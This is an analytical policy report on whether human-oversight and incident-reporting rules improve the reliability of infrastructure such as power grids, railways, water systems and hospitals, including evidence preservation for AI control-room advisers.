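Companies most often fail to record what the person saw. A log may contain a warning that was two clicks away from the approval button, so the system should save an image of the screen or enough data to recreate it. Device clocks should also be synchronized. After the 2003 blackout, investigators spent a great deal of time reconciling records with inconsistent timestamps.

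These records take up too little space for storage to be a good reason not to keep them. At 5 MB per recommendation, a system making 400 recommendations a day would produce about 730 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Getting the provider to keep old model versions in working order is harder, and the operating company should require it in its contract.

### Restoring service without losing the evidence

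Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires notifying the authorities before an investigation alters the system. This can make it harder to restore service, because the quickest remedy may be to replace the faulty version, and the European Commission's draft guidance counts a software update as an alteration.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. The Act requires the provider to inform the authorities, not to wait for their permission. Its wording also covers investigations, so it arguably does not cover a change made only to restore service, although a cautious provider would not rely on this. A sensible order would be:

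1. The control room switches to its fallback mode, leaving the faulty version untouched.
2. The provider copies the model, its settings and the logs, and records a digital fingerprint of each file to show that nobody has changed it.
3. The provider informs the authority.
4. The provider installs an earlier or corrected version.

If the fallback mode cannot run the network safely for long, the provider may have only minutes for the middle steps, so it should automate the copying and prepare the message in advance.

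An American case shows that a company can restore service and investigate at the same time. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a grid company whose quarterly update to its computer model of the grid caused the control software to send invalid instructions to power stations. The source of the error was not obvious because the data had passed through one vendor's tool, an in-house tool and another vendor's control platform. Operators directed power stations by phone, and because the company still had both the previous model and the updated one, it could go back to the previous model while it continued to investigate.

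The EU rule may rarely apply to power, water and road traffic if the Commission keeps its proposed exemption for those sectors. Operating companies would then need to write the same steps into their contracts.

### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents might reveal a fault that several companies share. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and holds well over 1,000 incidents. People submit links, mostly to news stories, and editors group those about the same event. Each entry gives a date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer, and the people harmed. Some also give a likely technical cause, usually inferred from press coverage. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to scan the news.

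Neither is much use for finding the causes of infrastructure incidents. Journalists would report the Californian outage as a power cut, and no AI database would list it unless somebody revealed the adviser's role. Near misses in control rooms rarely reach the news.

In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* to make reports from different countries comparable. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the date and place, the system involved, the type and severity of harm, the industry, the data and model, and how independently the system acts.

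Reports in this format could reveal that several grid companies had trouble with the same switching adviser. But the framework does not require reports to include the exact inputs, what the operator's screen showed or a second-by-second timeline, so an analyst could not work out why the adviser failed.

Grid regulators could combine the two kinds of report. The form in NERC's *Brief Report Template* already has fields for the company, the time, a short description and a proposed category. NERC could add the AI product, its provider and its version, then pass those fields to an international database without any details of the network. If reports matched, investigators would know whose records to compare, though a match would not prove a common cause because each company feeds the adviser its own data.

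## Evidence on whether oversight rules improve reliability

Supporters of human oversight often treat three claims as one: that people make automated systems more reliable, that a law requiring people makes them more reliable, and that such a law makes somebody answerable for failures, even if failures remain as common. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing similar systems with and without people. To test the second, they also have to estimate what companies would have done without the law, because it has no effect if it only requires what they already do. Evidence of accountability is found in records, penalties and public decisions, and may not appear in outage figures at all.

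### Switching power with and without approval

When a falling tree damages a local power line, a utility can often reconnect many of the line's customers before a crew arrives. Sensors locate the fault, switches open on both sides of it, and another switch connects the undamaged stretch beyond it to a neighbouring line. Utilities call the software that does this FLISR, for fault location, isolation and service restoration. It usually takes less than a minute when it acts by itself, but can take five minutes or more if a control-room operator has to validate the switching.

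The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) compares the two arrangements using data from 266 operations at five utilities between April 2013 and March 2014.

| | Operator validates | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without FLISR | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
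| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer-minutes lost, estimate without FLISR | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer-minutes lost, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automatic switching did better on both measures, but much of the 20-point gap in customers interrupted comes from a counting rule. The industry counts an interruption as sustained only if it lasts at least five minutes. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers and takes 90 minutes to repair, but a neighbouring line can supply 600 of them. If software reconnects those 600 after one minute, the statistics count 400 interrupted customers. If an operator reconnects them after six minutes, the statistics count all 1,000. The customer-minutes lost are 36,600 with the software and 39,600 with the operator, compared with 90,000 without any switching. In this example, automation reduces the number of customers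 counted as interrupted by 60% relative to the operator, but reduces customer-minutes lost by only about 8%.

The six-point gap in minutes is the fairer figure, but it may not be due to the operators. CenterPoint, in Houston, required validation. Duke, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company used full automation, and NSTAR, in Massachusetts, switched from validation to automation during 2013, so the comparison is partly between Houston and other places. The faults also differed. Without FLISR, the average affected customer would have lost power for about 65 minutes in the validated group and 89 minutes in the automatic one.

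NSTAR tried all 166 of its switching schemes with operator validation before letting them run without it. Comparing the same lines before and after that change would have been a cleaner test, because it would have removed most of the differences between utilities, but the review gives only combined results.

Its headline totals are also doubtful. It reports that FLISR spared about 270,000 customers an interruption and saved 38 million customer-minutes, but the detailed tables add up to about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes. The 38 million even exceeds the tables' total for the minutes customers would have lost without FLISR, which is 35.8 million. The percentages follow from the tables, so they are safer to use.

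The review suggests that, for this task, waiting for a person slightly reduces reliability. It does not test the effect of a law, because the utilities chose how to run their switches, whereas a law like the original version of SB 1011 would have required the slower arrangement everywhere. The review also counts customers and minutes, not dangerous switching. Stopping the software from re-energising a wire that has fallen in a street may justify many lost minutes, but these figures do not measure how often operators do so. The findings also do not apply to a water works, where a five-minute wait would usually do almost no harm.

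Later figures show that automation helps, but they don't isolate the operator's effect. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, automated switching enabled a 43.5% reduction in annual outage minutes from 2012 under normal conditions, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This figure compares the automated grid with the earlier one, so it doesn't measure how the same switches would perform under an operator's control. In July 2026 a consultancy was still citing the 2014 review. Marks (2026) attributed the review's 45% reduction in interrupted customers to "automated fault response", although that figure combines the automatic operations with the validated ones.

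Better comparisons would need a common test. An expert quoted in T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* said that no standardised performance tests existed for these systems, and that the Electric Power Research Institute was working on a framework for them. Such tests could include deliberately introduced errors to see whether validation stops them.

### Trains that brake by themselves

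Positive train control reverses the usual roles, with an automated system supervising the driver. It brakes a train when the driver is about to cause a collision, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch set the wrong way. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people and injured 102 (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Positive train control system*, 2026). After two extensions, railways had until the end of 2020 to finish installing it.

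The law clearly changed what railways did. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* reports that the NTSB had pressed for positive train control since about 1970 and, by January 2021, had investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented. Those investigations are good evidence that drivers make mistakes a machine could correct, but they do not show how many accidents the installed system has prevented.

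Main-line collisions in the United States were already becoming much rarer before railroads were required to have positive train control (PTC). DiVito (2021) reports in *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* that they fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, and from 79 in 2005 to 19 in 2015. Attributing the whole improvement between 2005 and 2021 to PTC would mean crediting it with the 76% fall from 2005 to 2015, which came at least five years before the installation deadline.

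Broader accident rates are also a poor test. The rate of accidents caused by human factors rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles between 2013 and 2022, while railways were installing and then using positive train control, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). The increase does not show that the system failed, because it covers only some lines and some mistakes. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents. That is plausible, but such accidents are so rare that a few good years are weak evidence. The Transportation Research Board's *Impact of Positive Train Control*, a proposal for a $150,000 study, describes a "great need" to examine how the requirement has improved safety.

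Positive train control does not prevent trains moving at "restricted speed" from hitting the train in front. These trains may go no faster than 20 mph, and the driver must be able to stop within half the distance they can see, so safety still depends on the driver's judgement of distance. On 2 March 2024 a Norfolk Southern train ran into the back of another, and the NTSB named this gap in positive train control as a contributing factor, according to Trains' *NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research* (2025).

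Britain offers a better comparison because *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) sorts accidents by whether automatic train protection could have prevented them. Inquiries had repeatedly recommended such protection before regulations in 1999 required a simpler version, the Train Protection and Warning System (Eves, *Railways*). This system stops many trains that pass a red signal or approach one too fast. If the system works, the preventable accidents should have fallen more steeply than the others.

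| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 1992 to 2001 | 2002 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable by automatic protection | 4 | 0 |
| Not preventable by it | 5 | 2 |
| Billion train-kilometres | 4.6 | 10.0 |

The preventable accidents disappeared, but the rate of the others also fell by about 82%, presumably because track, trains and working practices improved. If the preventable accidents had followed the same trend, the expected number in Britain after 2001 would have been 4 × 2 ÷ 5 = 1.6, and the chance of having none would have been e^(−1.6), or about 20%. The fatal accident record therefore fits well with the system having worked, but is not enough on its own to show that it did.

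Near misses are more numerous than accidents and more informative. The Office of Rail and Road's *Signals passed at danger* reports that serious cases of trains passing red signals, and the risk from them, have fallen greatly since the system was introduced. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but it measures the mistake that the system corrects. This evidence and the system's simple, well-understood mechanism make a real benefit likely.

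Automatic protection cannot do much about slippery rails. On 21 October 2024, a train at Talerddig in Wales failed to stop in a passing loop and hit another head-on at around 30 mph. One passenger died and four people were seriously injured, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2026). RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* notes that the line used the European Train Control System, a more advanced form of protection, but the wheels had poor grip.

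### A person at the level crossing

Keeping a person in control of railway level crossings seems to save lives. At what British researchers call railway-controlled crossings, a signaller or crossing keeper traditionally checks that the barriers are down and the road is clear before the signals let a train proceed. At automatic crossings, the approaching train triggers the warning lights and usually lowers the barriers, but nobody has to confirm that the road is clear. Passive crossings have neither human control nor automatic warnings, so road users must check for trains themselves.

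Railway-controlled crossings had the best safety record of the three types between 1946 and 2009, according to *Fatal accidents at railway level crossings in Great Britain 1946–2009*. Evans and Hughes (2019), in *Traverses, delays and fatalities at railway level crossings in Great Britain*, used a fairer measure, the number of deaths for each time a road user crossed the line. The risk was lowest for vehicle occupants at railway-controlled crossings and about a thousand times as high for pedestrians at passive crossings, although much of that gap must come from being on foot and having no barrier.

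Removing staff from level crossings may also have caused a temporary rise in fatal collisions. Evans counted 16 fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles at crossings in 1977 to 1981 and 30 in 1982 to 1986, while train traffic fell slightly. He suggested that replacing staffed crossings with certain automatic types might explain the rise. The number fell to 20 in the next five years.

Older government figures suggest the opposite. In Hansard (1978), the transport secretary, William Rodgers, gave the chance of an accident at a single crossing from 1969 to 1977. A gated crossing had a reportable accident once in 24 years, and an automatic one once in 57 years. Fatalities were almost equally rare at both types, occurring once in 446 years at a gated crossing and once in 455 years at an automatic one. But the figures do not account for train and vehicle traffic at each crossing, and they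 end before the rise in the early 1980s.

The railways also chose which crossings to automate, so the types of crossing may differ in traffic, visibility and train speed. Controlled crossings have another safeguard besides the person, because the signals hold the train back until the check is complete. Some newer British crossings keep that interlock but use radar to detect obstacles. If they prove equally safe, the benefit will have come mainly from the check and the interlock, rather than from having a human do the check.

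Controlled crossings are safer than automatic ones but cause longer delays. Evans and Hughes found that the value of the time saved by automatic crossings typically outweighs the cost of the extra casualties. Britain has nevertheless kept many controlled crossings, in effect accepting delays in return for fewer deaths. A law requiring a human check could therefore make a service safer but less punctual, so a legislator who promises "reliability" needs to specify whether that means safety or punctuality.

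### One person in the cab or two

Since June 2024, US rules have required most trains to have at least two crew members, usually a driver and a conductor. The second person is a backup and does not oversee software, but the evidence is relevant because regulators faced the same question of how to show that an extra person prevents accidents.

The Federal Railroad Administration could not show with accident data that one-person train crews were less safe than larger ones, and in 2019 it withdrew a proposed rule on crew size for that reason. Trains magazine reported that the agency's head cited a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which the railways' trade association had paid for. A federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not dealt with safety concerns raised in public comments. When the agency issued its 2024 rule on crew size, it still had too little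 data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

Railways and trade groups challenged the rule and lost in August 2026. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) sets out the agency's reasons:

- Freight trains were getting longer, some reaching nearly three miles, and accidents caused by human factors were increasing.
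- Research on the mental demands of running a train raised concerns about working alone.
- Positive train control was new, sometimes broke down and did not do all of a conductor's safety work.
- Railway workers and others described accidents that a second person had prevented or made less serious.

These are reasonable grounds for caution, but only the last includes field evidence of what a second person does. One former driver described a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a small child on the track after the horn and bell had failed to do so. Others described conductors who opened blocked crossings for ambulances. These accounts show that a second person sometimes saves a life, but not how often, or whether two people sometimes distract each other.

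The accident trend only weakly supports the rule. Most trains already had two people on board while human-factor accidents rose by 41%, so one-person crews cannot have been the main cause of the rise. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* reports that these accidents fell by 19.7% in 2025, the first full year under the rule. The rule should not be credited with this drop either, because it changed nothing for most trains.

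Opponents have no better numbers. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *What the Data Say About Train Crew Size* found no correlation in federal accident forms between crew size and the number or severity of accidents. But the forms cover only trains that had accidents, so, like the robotaxi crash reports, they lack the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Small railways with simpler operations are also more likely to use one person, which could hide any danger from doing so. A review by the Government of Canada (1997) reported that railways with single drivers considered their own safety records excellent, but those railways had an obvious interest in saying so.

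A reliable comparison of one-person and two-person train crews would need data from a great deal of traffic. If one-person crews had 20% more human-factor accidents than the 2022 average of 1.34 per million train-miles, researchers would need about 155 million train-miles with one-person crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. They would need more if they did not know the two-person rate exactly, and far more to detect a difference in disasters. In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fire killed 47 people, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident.

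The court did not require such proof. It held that the agency could act before enough accidents had happened to settle the question statistically, and it noted that the railways had not shown that crew size has no effect. The court was deciding whether the rule was legally reasonable. It remains uncertain whether two-person crews are safer and whether the legal duty has any effect.

The rule does more for accountability. A large railway that wants to use one-person crews must submit a risk assessment, and the public has 60 days to comment on it. The agency approves the plan only if it is at least as safe as using two people, and the railway must then report safety data every year. Many smaller railways need only notify the agency and follow certain safety rules. The agency will at least know which railways use one-person crews. If it also collected the miles each crew type travelled, the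 annual reports could eventually provide the comparison that both sides lacked.

### Rules that change the control room

Rules that strengthen the human role are harder to evaluate when many other things change at the same time. US nuclear plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, the year after Three Mile Island, and about 90% by 2002. Over that period plants improved their displays, emergency procedures and simulator training. But they also shortened their refuelling shutdowns, and companies that specialised in running reactors bought many of the plants. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise in output came from better control rooms, and output is in any case a poor guide to how a crew would handle an accident.

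It is hard to tell whether certifying grid operators improves reliability. NERC's standards became mandatory in 2007, and they covered tree-trimming and relays as well as control-room operators, so any later drop in blackouts could have come from better tree-trimming. Researchers also cannot easily compare certified with uncertified operators, because certification is compulsory.

The most important choice in evaluating control-room rules for pipelines is to measure the time from rupture to shutdown, not the number of ruptures. A federal rule published in December 2009 requires companies to define controllers' responsibilities, manage alarms and limit fatigue, but companies did not have to follow it until 2011. In July 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Its controllers received alarms for more than 17 hours but misread them and restarted the line twice, pumping out most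 of the oil that spilled. Better control-room practice could not have prevented the corrosion and cracking that broke the pipe, but it could have stopped the pumps much sooner. An evaluation should therefore compare shutdown times before and after the rule and allow for improvements in leak-detection software.

Accident investigations give some idea of the problems that oversight rules have to overcome. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2024* links several British incidents, including a passenger's death at Stratford station in London, to staff having difficulty moving quickly from undemanding work to a safety-critical task. This resembles the laboratory findings on monitoring and supports training and better job design. But investigators don't see the many occasions when staff coped, so their reports can't show how reliable staff usually are.

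Oversight duties written specifically for AI in infrastructure have produced few results so far, because California's bills failed and the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply. The EU's exemption for older systems could help researchers, because some companies will run covered and exempt versions of similar software side by side. Newer software may be more reliable regardless of the law, so a fair comparison would need failure records for both versions from before the duties begin, which operating companies would have to start keeping now.

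## Evidence on whether reporting improves reliability

Reports improve reliability only if somebody uses them to fix something. It is hard to measure whether this happens, because the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × share of events reported

Suppose automated systems at a group of utilities contribute to 100 hazardous events in a year, and staff report 30% of them, so the authority receives 30 reports. Over the next year, repairs cut events to 80, and staff who now trust the scheme report 60% of them, so the authority receives 48 reports. Events have fallen by 20% but reports have risen by 60%, and anyone who saw only the reports would think the software was getting worse. A bad scheme can have the opposite effect. If events rose to 120 but frightened staff reported only 20% of them, the authority would receive 24 reports and might think the problem was shrinking.

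In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied laws that make companies tell customers about stolen personal data. Known breaches rose after states passed these laws, partly because companies had previously been free to keep quiet, so the researchers measured the laws' effect by counting identity thefts, which victims report separately.

A convincing study of a reporting scheme needs an outcome like this, such as derailments, failed water samples or minutes without power, which people count in the same way whether or not the scheme exists. The study also needs a comparison group, because most of these outcomes change for reasons other than the scheme.

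### Close calls on American railways

The best test in transport is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that the Federal Railroad Administration began in 2007. It is based largely on NASA's reporting system for pilots. A railway worker reports an unsafe event or condition to a neutral body, which removes the names. A team of union members, managers and a federal inspector then looks for the causes and recommends a correction. The railway's managers decide whether to carry it out. Each railway's agreement protects workers from discipline for certain kinds of event.

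Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed trials at parts of four railways for five years each. The railways were Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, but the results identify the sites only by number.

| Site | Derailments counted | Before, or low use | After, or high use | Change | Change at comparison site |
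|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caused by human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9%, not significant |
| 2 | Caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison site |
| 3 | In the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, not significant | No comparison site |
| 4 | All, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

Site 1 gives the strongest result. Its comparison site belonged to the same railway and answered to the same senior manager. If Site 1's rate had risen 9%, as the comparison site's did, it would have been about 5.3. The actual rate was about 46% lower. This result calls for caution because Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, which left more room for improvement, and because it ran another safety programme aimed at human error during part of the same period.

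Derailments at Site 4 fell by 32%, but the rest of the railway improved even more. Without that comparison, Site 4 would have looked like a success. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison site, so their improvements could also have been smaller than those elsewhere. Ranney and colleagues count three sites as successes, but only one of them has a comparison to support it.

At Site 2, there is a convincing explanation of how reporting could improve safety. A train that runs through a switch set against it can damage the switch, which can then derail the next train. Crews used to try to fix the damage themselves, sometimes badly, to avoid punishment. Once they were protected from punishment, they told their managers, who had the switch repaired immediately. Ranney and colleagues compared months in which somebody reported such a switch with all other months, including almost four years before the scheme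 began. After adjusting for snowfall, they found a reduction of close to 50%. However, they chose this comparison after looking at the pattern of reports, which makes the result less persuasive.

The benefit at Site 2 seems to have come from quick repairs rather than the review team's analysis, since trains kept running through misaligned switches. A control room could get the same benefit if operators who notice that an AI adviser has the wrong outage list can get it corrected during the shift, before anyone analyses the report.

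At Site 1, reports and harm moved in opposite directions. The railway's records of minor incidents, mainly run-through switches, rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month after tracking improved, while the cost of human-factors incidents per 100,000 cars fell by 53%. That fall was not statistically significant, and the calculation left out a month with a single derailment that cost more than $2 million. That month may have mattered more to the railway's finances than all the small incidents.

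Site 4, by contrast, had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site but no measurable benefit. Some workers seem to have filed reports mainly to escape discipline, with too little detail for anyone to find a cause. The share of surveyed workers who were willing to report fell from 82% to 62% over the trial. The reasons they gave included the effort involved, fear of punishment and doubt that anything would change.

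Site 3 also had 39% fewer disciplinary hearings, which Ranney and colleagues estimate saved $890,000. The saving is real, but the drop in hearings is poor evidence of safety because the scheme itself protected workers from discipline. For the same reason, the researchers rejected the number of licence withdrawals for speeding as a measure.

### Slow analysis and unfinished repairs

The scheme later spread, mostly among passenger railways, and its effects became harder to detect. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, report that accident rates were lower at participating railways in some cases, but not consistently over time. They could not separate the scheme's effect from that of other safety measures.

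They found serious weaknesses in what happened to the reports:

- NASA took 30 to 90 days to process a report. At least 30 of those days were a deliberate delay to hide the reporter's identity.
- When a report lacked detail and NASA contacted the reporter, only about 50% to 60% responded.
- Only one railway had a formal process for recording corrections and tracking whether anyone carried them out.
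- Review teams often lacked the time to analyse reports properly, because most members had other jobs.

NASA can warn a railway about an urgent hazard within about five days, so the delay is tolerable for a badly placed sign or a confusing rule. The delay would be a bigger problem for an AI model that its provider updates every month, because the railway could be running a version three updates newer by the time a review team received the report.

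Even the corrections that railways recorded were often weak. Multer and colleagues classified 232 of them and found that 43.5% were administrative, such as a changed procedure, and 27.2% were symbolic, such as a sign. Only 15.5% were engineering changes, which tend to be more reliable because they do not depend on people remembering them.

The pandemic also distorted the counts. Reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when railways ran fewer trains and laid off staff. A regulator who used the count to measure safety would have mistaken this drop for an improvement.

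The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examines how a newer trial ran at three terminals of a large freight railway and whether workers trusted it, but not whether accidents fell. Many workers were wary, perhaps because the trial was due to last 12 months and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. One review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and changed the wording locally. The team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but did not recommend the change there. When many companies use the same software, a report loses most of its value if only the first company receives the warning.

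### Relay errors on the power grid

The power grid has a longer record of errors by automated equipment. When a protective relay disconnects a healthy line, or fails to disconnect a faulty one, engineers call it a misoperation. Grid companies report misoperations to NERC every quarter.

The usual measure is the misoperation rate, which ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* defines as the number of misoperations divided by all protection system operations, expressed as a percentage. Unlike the robotaxi crash reports, this rate accounts for how often the equipment acted. A tripped line also leaves an electronic record, so it is harder to overlook than a near miss in a control room. A reporting law for AI could use a similar rate by requiring companies to state how many recommendations a system made and how many were wrong.

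Recent figures are encouraging. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) describes a downward trend in the number, rate and impact of misoperations. In the Midwest, the rate fell to nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. In the West, 53 of 1,223 operations (4.3%) were misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. With numbers this small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.3% to 5.6%, so a change from one quarter to the next means little.

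It is unclear how much of the improvement came from reporting. The reporting duty applied across the grid, so there are no similar companies without it to compare them with. Companies were also replacing old relays, and NERC's rules require them to investigate and correct misoperations as well as report them. The misoperation rate can also fall without any improvement. If a region has 60 misoperations among 1,000 operations, its rate is 6%. If a stormy year brings 500 more operations, all correct, the rate falls to 4% with the same number of misoperations.

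The reports have at least helped engineers see where to look. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common type of misoperation, which suggests checking for settings that are too sensitive. But analysis has lagged behind data collection. Although some regional bodies already publish their own studies, a NERC working group was still planning its first annual in-depth report on misoperations for the end of 2026 (NERC, 2026).

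Power station owners also report breakdowns to NERC, yet their forced outage rate rose to 9.2% in 2025 after rarely exceeding 8% in the past, according to Utility Dive. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants accounted for most of the increase, and many of the large coal units are over 40 years old. A trend alone therefore can't show that reporting made power stations less reliable, or that it was the only reason relays improved.

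### Telling customers about unsafe water

The evidence for a duty to disclose is better in drinking water. In the late 1990s the United States began to require water systems to send customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of drinking-water standards. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) examined violations between 1990 and 2001 and found that the requirement reduced them significantly, and that the main effect lasted at least four years. They found no evidence that water systems did this by neglecting less visible standards.

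According to the Transparency Policy Project, an earlier study of Massachusetts by Bennear and Olmstead found that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%. The project also mentions a less optimistic federal report from 2011.

These studies cover real infrastructure and measure outcomes through routine tests, so the results would not change if staff became more or less willing to report near misses. However, water systems take many of the samples themselves, and a manager who wants to avoid an embarrassing letter could test at times and places likely to give good results. The duty was also quite different from incident reporting, because it required systems to give customers known test results once a year but did not require anyone to work out why a controller had failed.

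It is unclear why the disclosure worked. Fear of losing customers is an unlikely explanation, because most households cannot change their water supplier. Political pressure is more plausible, but Baker and colleagues found no evidence that water systems responded differently according to their customers' politics or demographics. Managers may have disliked admitting violations to everyone they served.

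### Hospitals

Hospitals have collected far more incident reports than utilities have collected about AI. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety*, reviewed 43 studies. Eight of them compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at what hospitals and health services did with the reports. The reports often led to new procedures, training or equipment, but there was little evidence that patients did better afterwards.

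Some individual hospitals did improve. Staff in a Chicago cancer department introduced checklists and a pause before each treatment in response to reports of radiation given to the wrong patient or body part. These errors then fell significantly. After another hospital began having two people check each prescription as it was dispensed, its medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. But if staff counted those errors through the reporting system, a drop in reporting could explain some of the fall.

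Under-reporting was severe in some places. Researchers who checked patient records at an English hospital found unplanned transfers to intensive care, unplanned returns to the operating theatre and unplanned readmissions, none of which were in the reporting system. But reports could also reveal events that the records missed. In an Australian intensive care unit where senior doctors encouraged reporting, the reports identified more preventable incidents than the records did, included near misses, and took fewer resources to collect. Using both is probably best, and a utility could do so by comparing staff reports with its automatic logs.

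Hospitals also struggle to act on the reports they receive. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, published in October 2025, cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports included written recommendations for preventing a repeat. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a 2018 commentary, argues that hospitals collect too much data and do too little with it, and that staff who see no results probably stop reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, also from October 2025, examines how staff report and what discourages them, but not whether reporting makes care safer.

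Reporting takes time from other work. Stavropoulou and colleagues quote an estimate that completing incident forms took up the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees in Britain's National Health Service. That is a small share of a workforce of more than a million, but it is a poor use of staff time if nobody reads most of the forms.

The hospital evidence applies best to near-miss reporting, which depends on busy staff noticing an event and choosing to record it. It applies less well to outages. Patients often deteriorate for reasons unrelated to their treatment, so it can be difficult to tell whether a hospital caused the harm. A grid company can see from its instruments when a breaker opened and how many customers lost power, which should make reports and repairs easier to check.

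### Data-breach laws

American data-breach laws provide a natural experiment, which hospitals and railways mostly lack. By the end of 2009, 45 states had adopted such laws, but in different years, so researchers could compare the change in a state that had just adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not.

Romanosky and colleagues studied whether laws requiring disclosure of data breaches reduced identity theft, using complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. The true effect may have been larger, because a breach letter can prompt people to notice and report a theft they would otherwise have missed.

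Later research suggests that the details of a law matter more than whether one exists. Kesari (2024) compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states that matched its earlier trend. According to the abstract, which Public Citizen reproduces, basic disclosure requirements had small effects, but requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced identity-theft reports by about 10%. Laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%. People may have ignored important warnings because they received too many trivial ones, or the extra letters may simply have led more people to report identity theft.

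Studies that count breaches directly disagree on whether notification laws reduce them. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, while *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that companies subject to the laws had significantly fewer. Both compared places with and without the laws, which is difficult because the laws also change which breaches become known. The second study found other signs of better behaviour, since companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise and to fix weak internal controls.

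One theory is that companies improve their security because they fear losing customers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot after hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of its main rival, Lowe's, within three miles, where customers could switch more easily, with 114 that did not. Over 20 weeks, they found no decline in sales at the stores near a Lowe's relative to the others.

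The sales figures varied so much that they are compatible with a fall of up to about 16%. Visits varied less, so a fall of more than about 5% in visits is unlikely. The theory therefore looks weak, even for shoppers who could easily go elsewhere, and it would be weaker still for a household with only one electricity network. For utilities, Kesari's result about notifying regulators is more relevant, because a regulator can order a repair or impose a penalty.

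The breach laws are evidence for setting thresholds carefully and sending reports to an authority that can act, but they are weaker evidence that reporting improves reliability. Someone whose card number is stolen can cancel the card once they are told, but a customer who learns that a switching adviser made a mistake last month can do almost nothing about the next one.

### A staged trial for utilities

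Like the oversight duties, reporting duties written specifically for AI in power and water have not yet produced similar evidence. The American crash-reporting order for automated vehicles also cannot provide such evidence, because it took effect for nearly all the companies at once and does not collect their mileage.

A regulator could do better by introducing a duty in stages across, say, 30 utilities:

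| Group of ten utilities | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No duty | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| B | No duty | No duty | Duty | Duty |
| C | No duty | No duty | No duty | Duty |

A lottery should decide which utilities have to report first. Lawmakers often start with the largest companies, which makes the effect of reporting hard to isolate because those companies also have more engineers and different networks. With a lottery, researchers could use year 1 to check whether the groups already differed, then compare the reliability of utilities with and without the duty during the same storms and heatwaves in years 2 and 3.

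The regulator would need outage data that do not depend on the reports. Smart meters and circuit breakers can record when customers lose power. Every utility in the trial, including those with no duty to report, would also have to log what its automated systems recommended or did. Independent engineers would then judge whether software had contributed to each outage, without knowing which utilities had to report.

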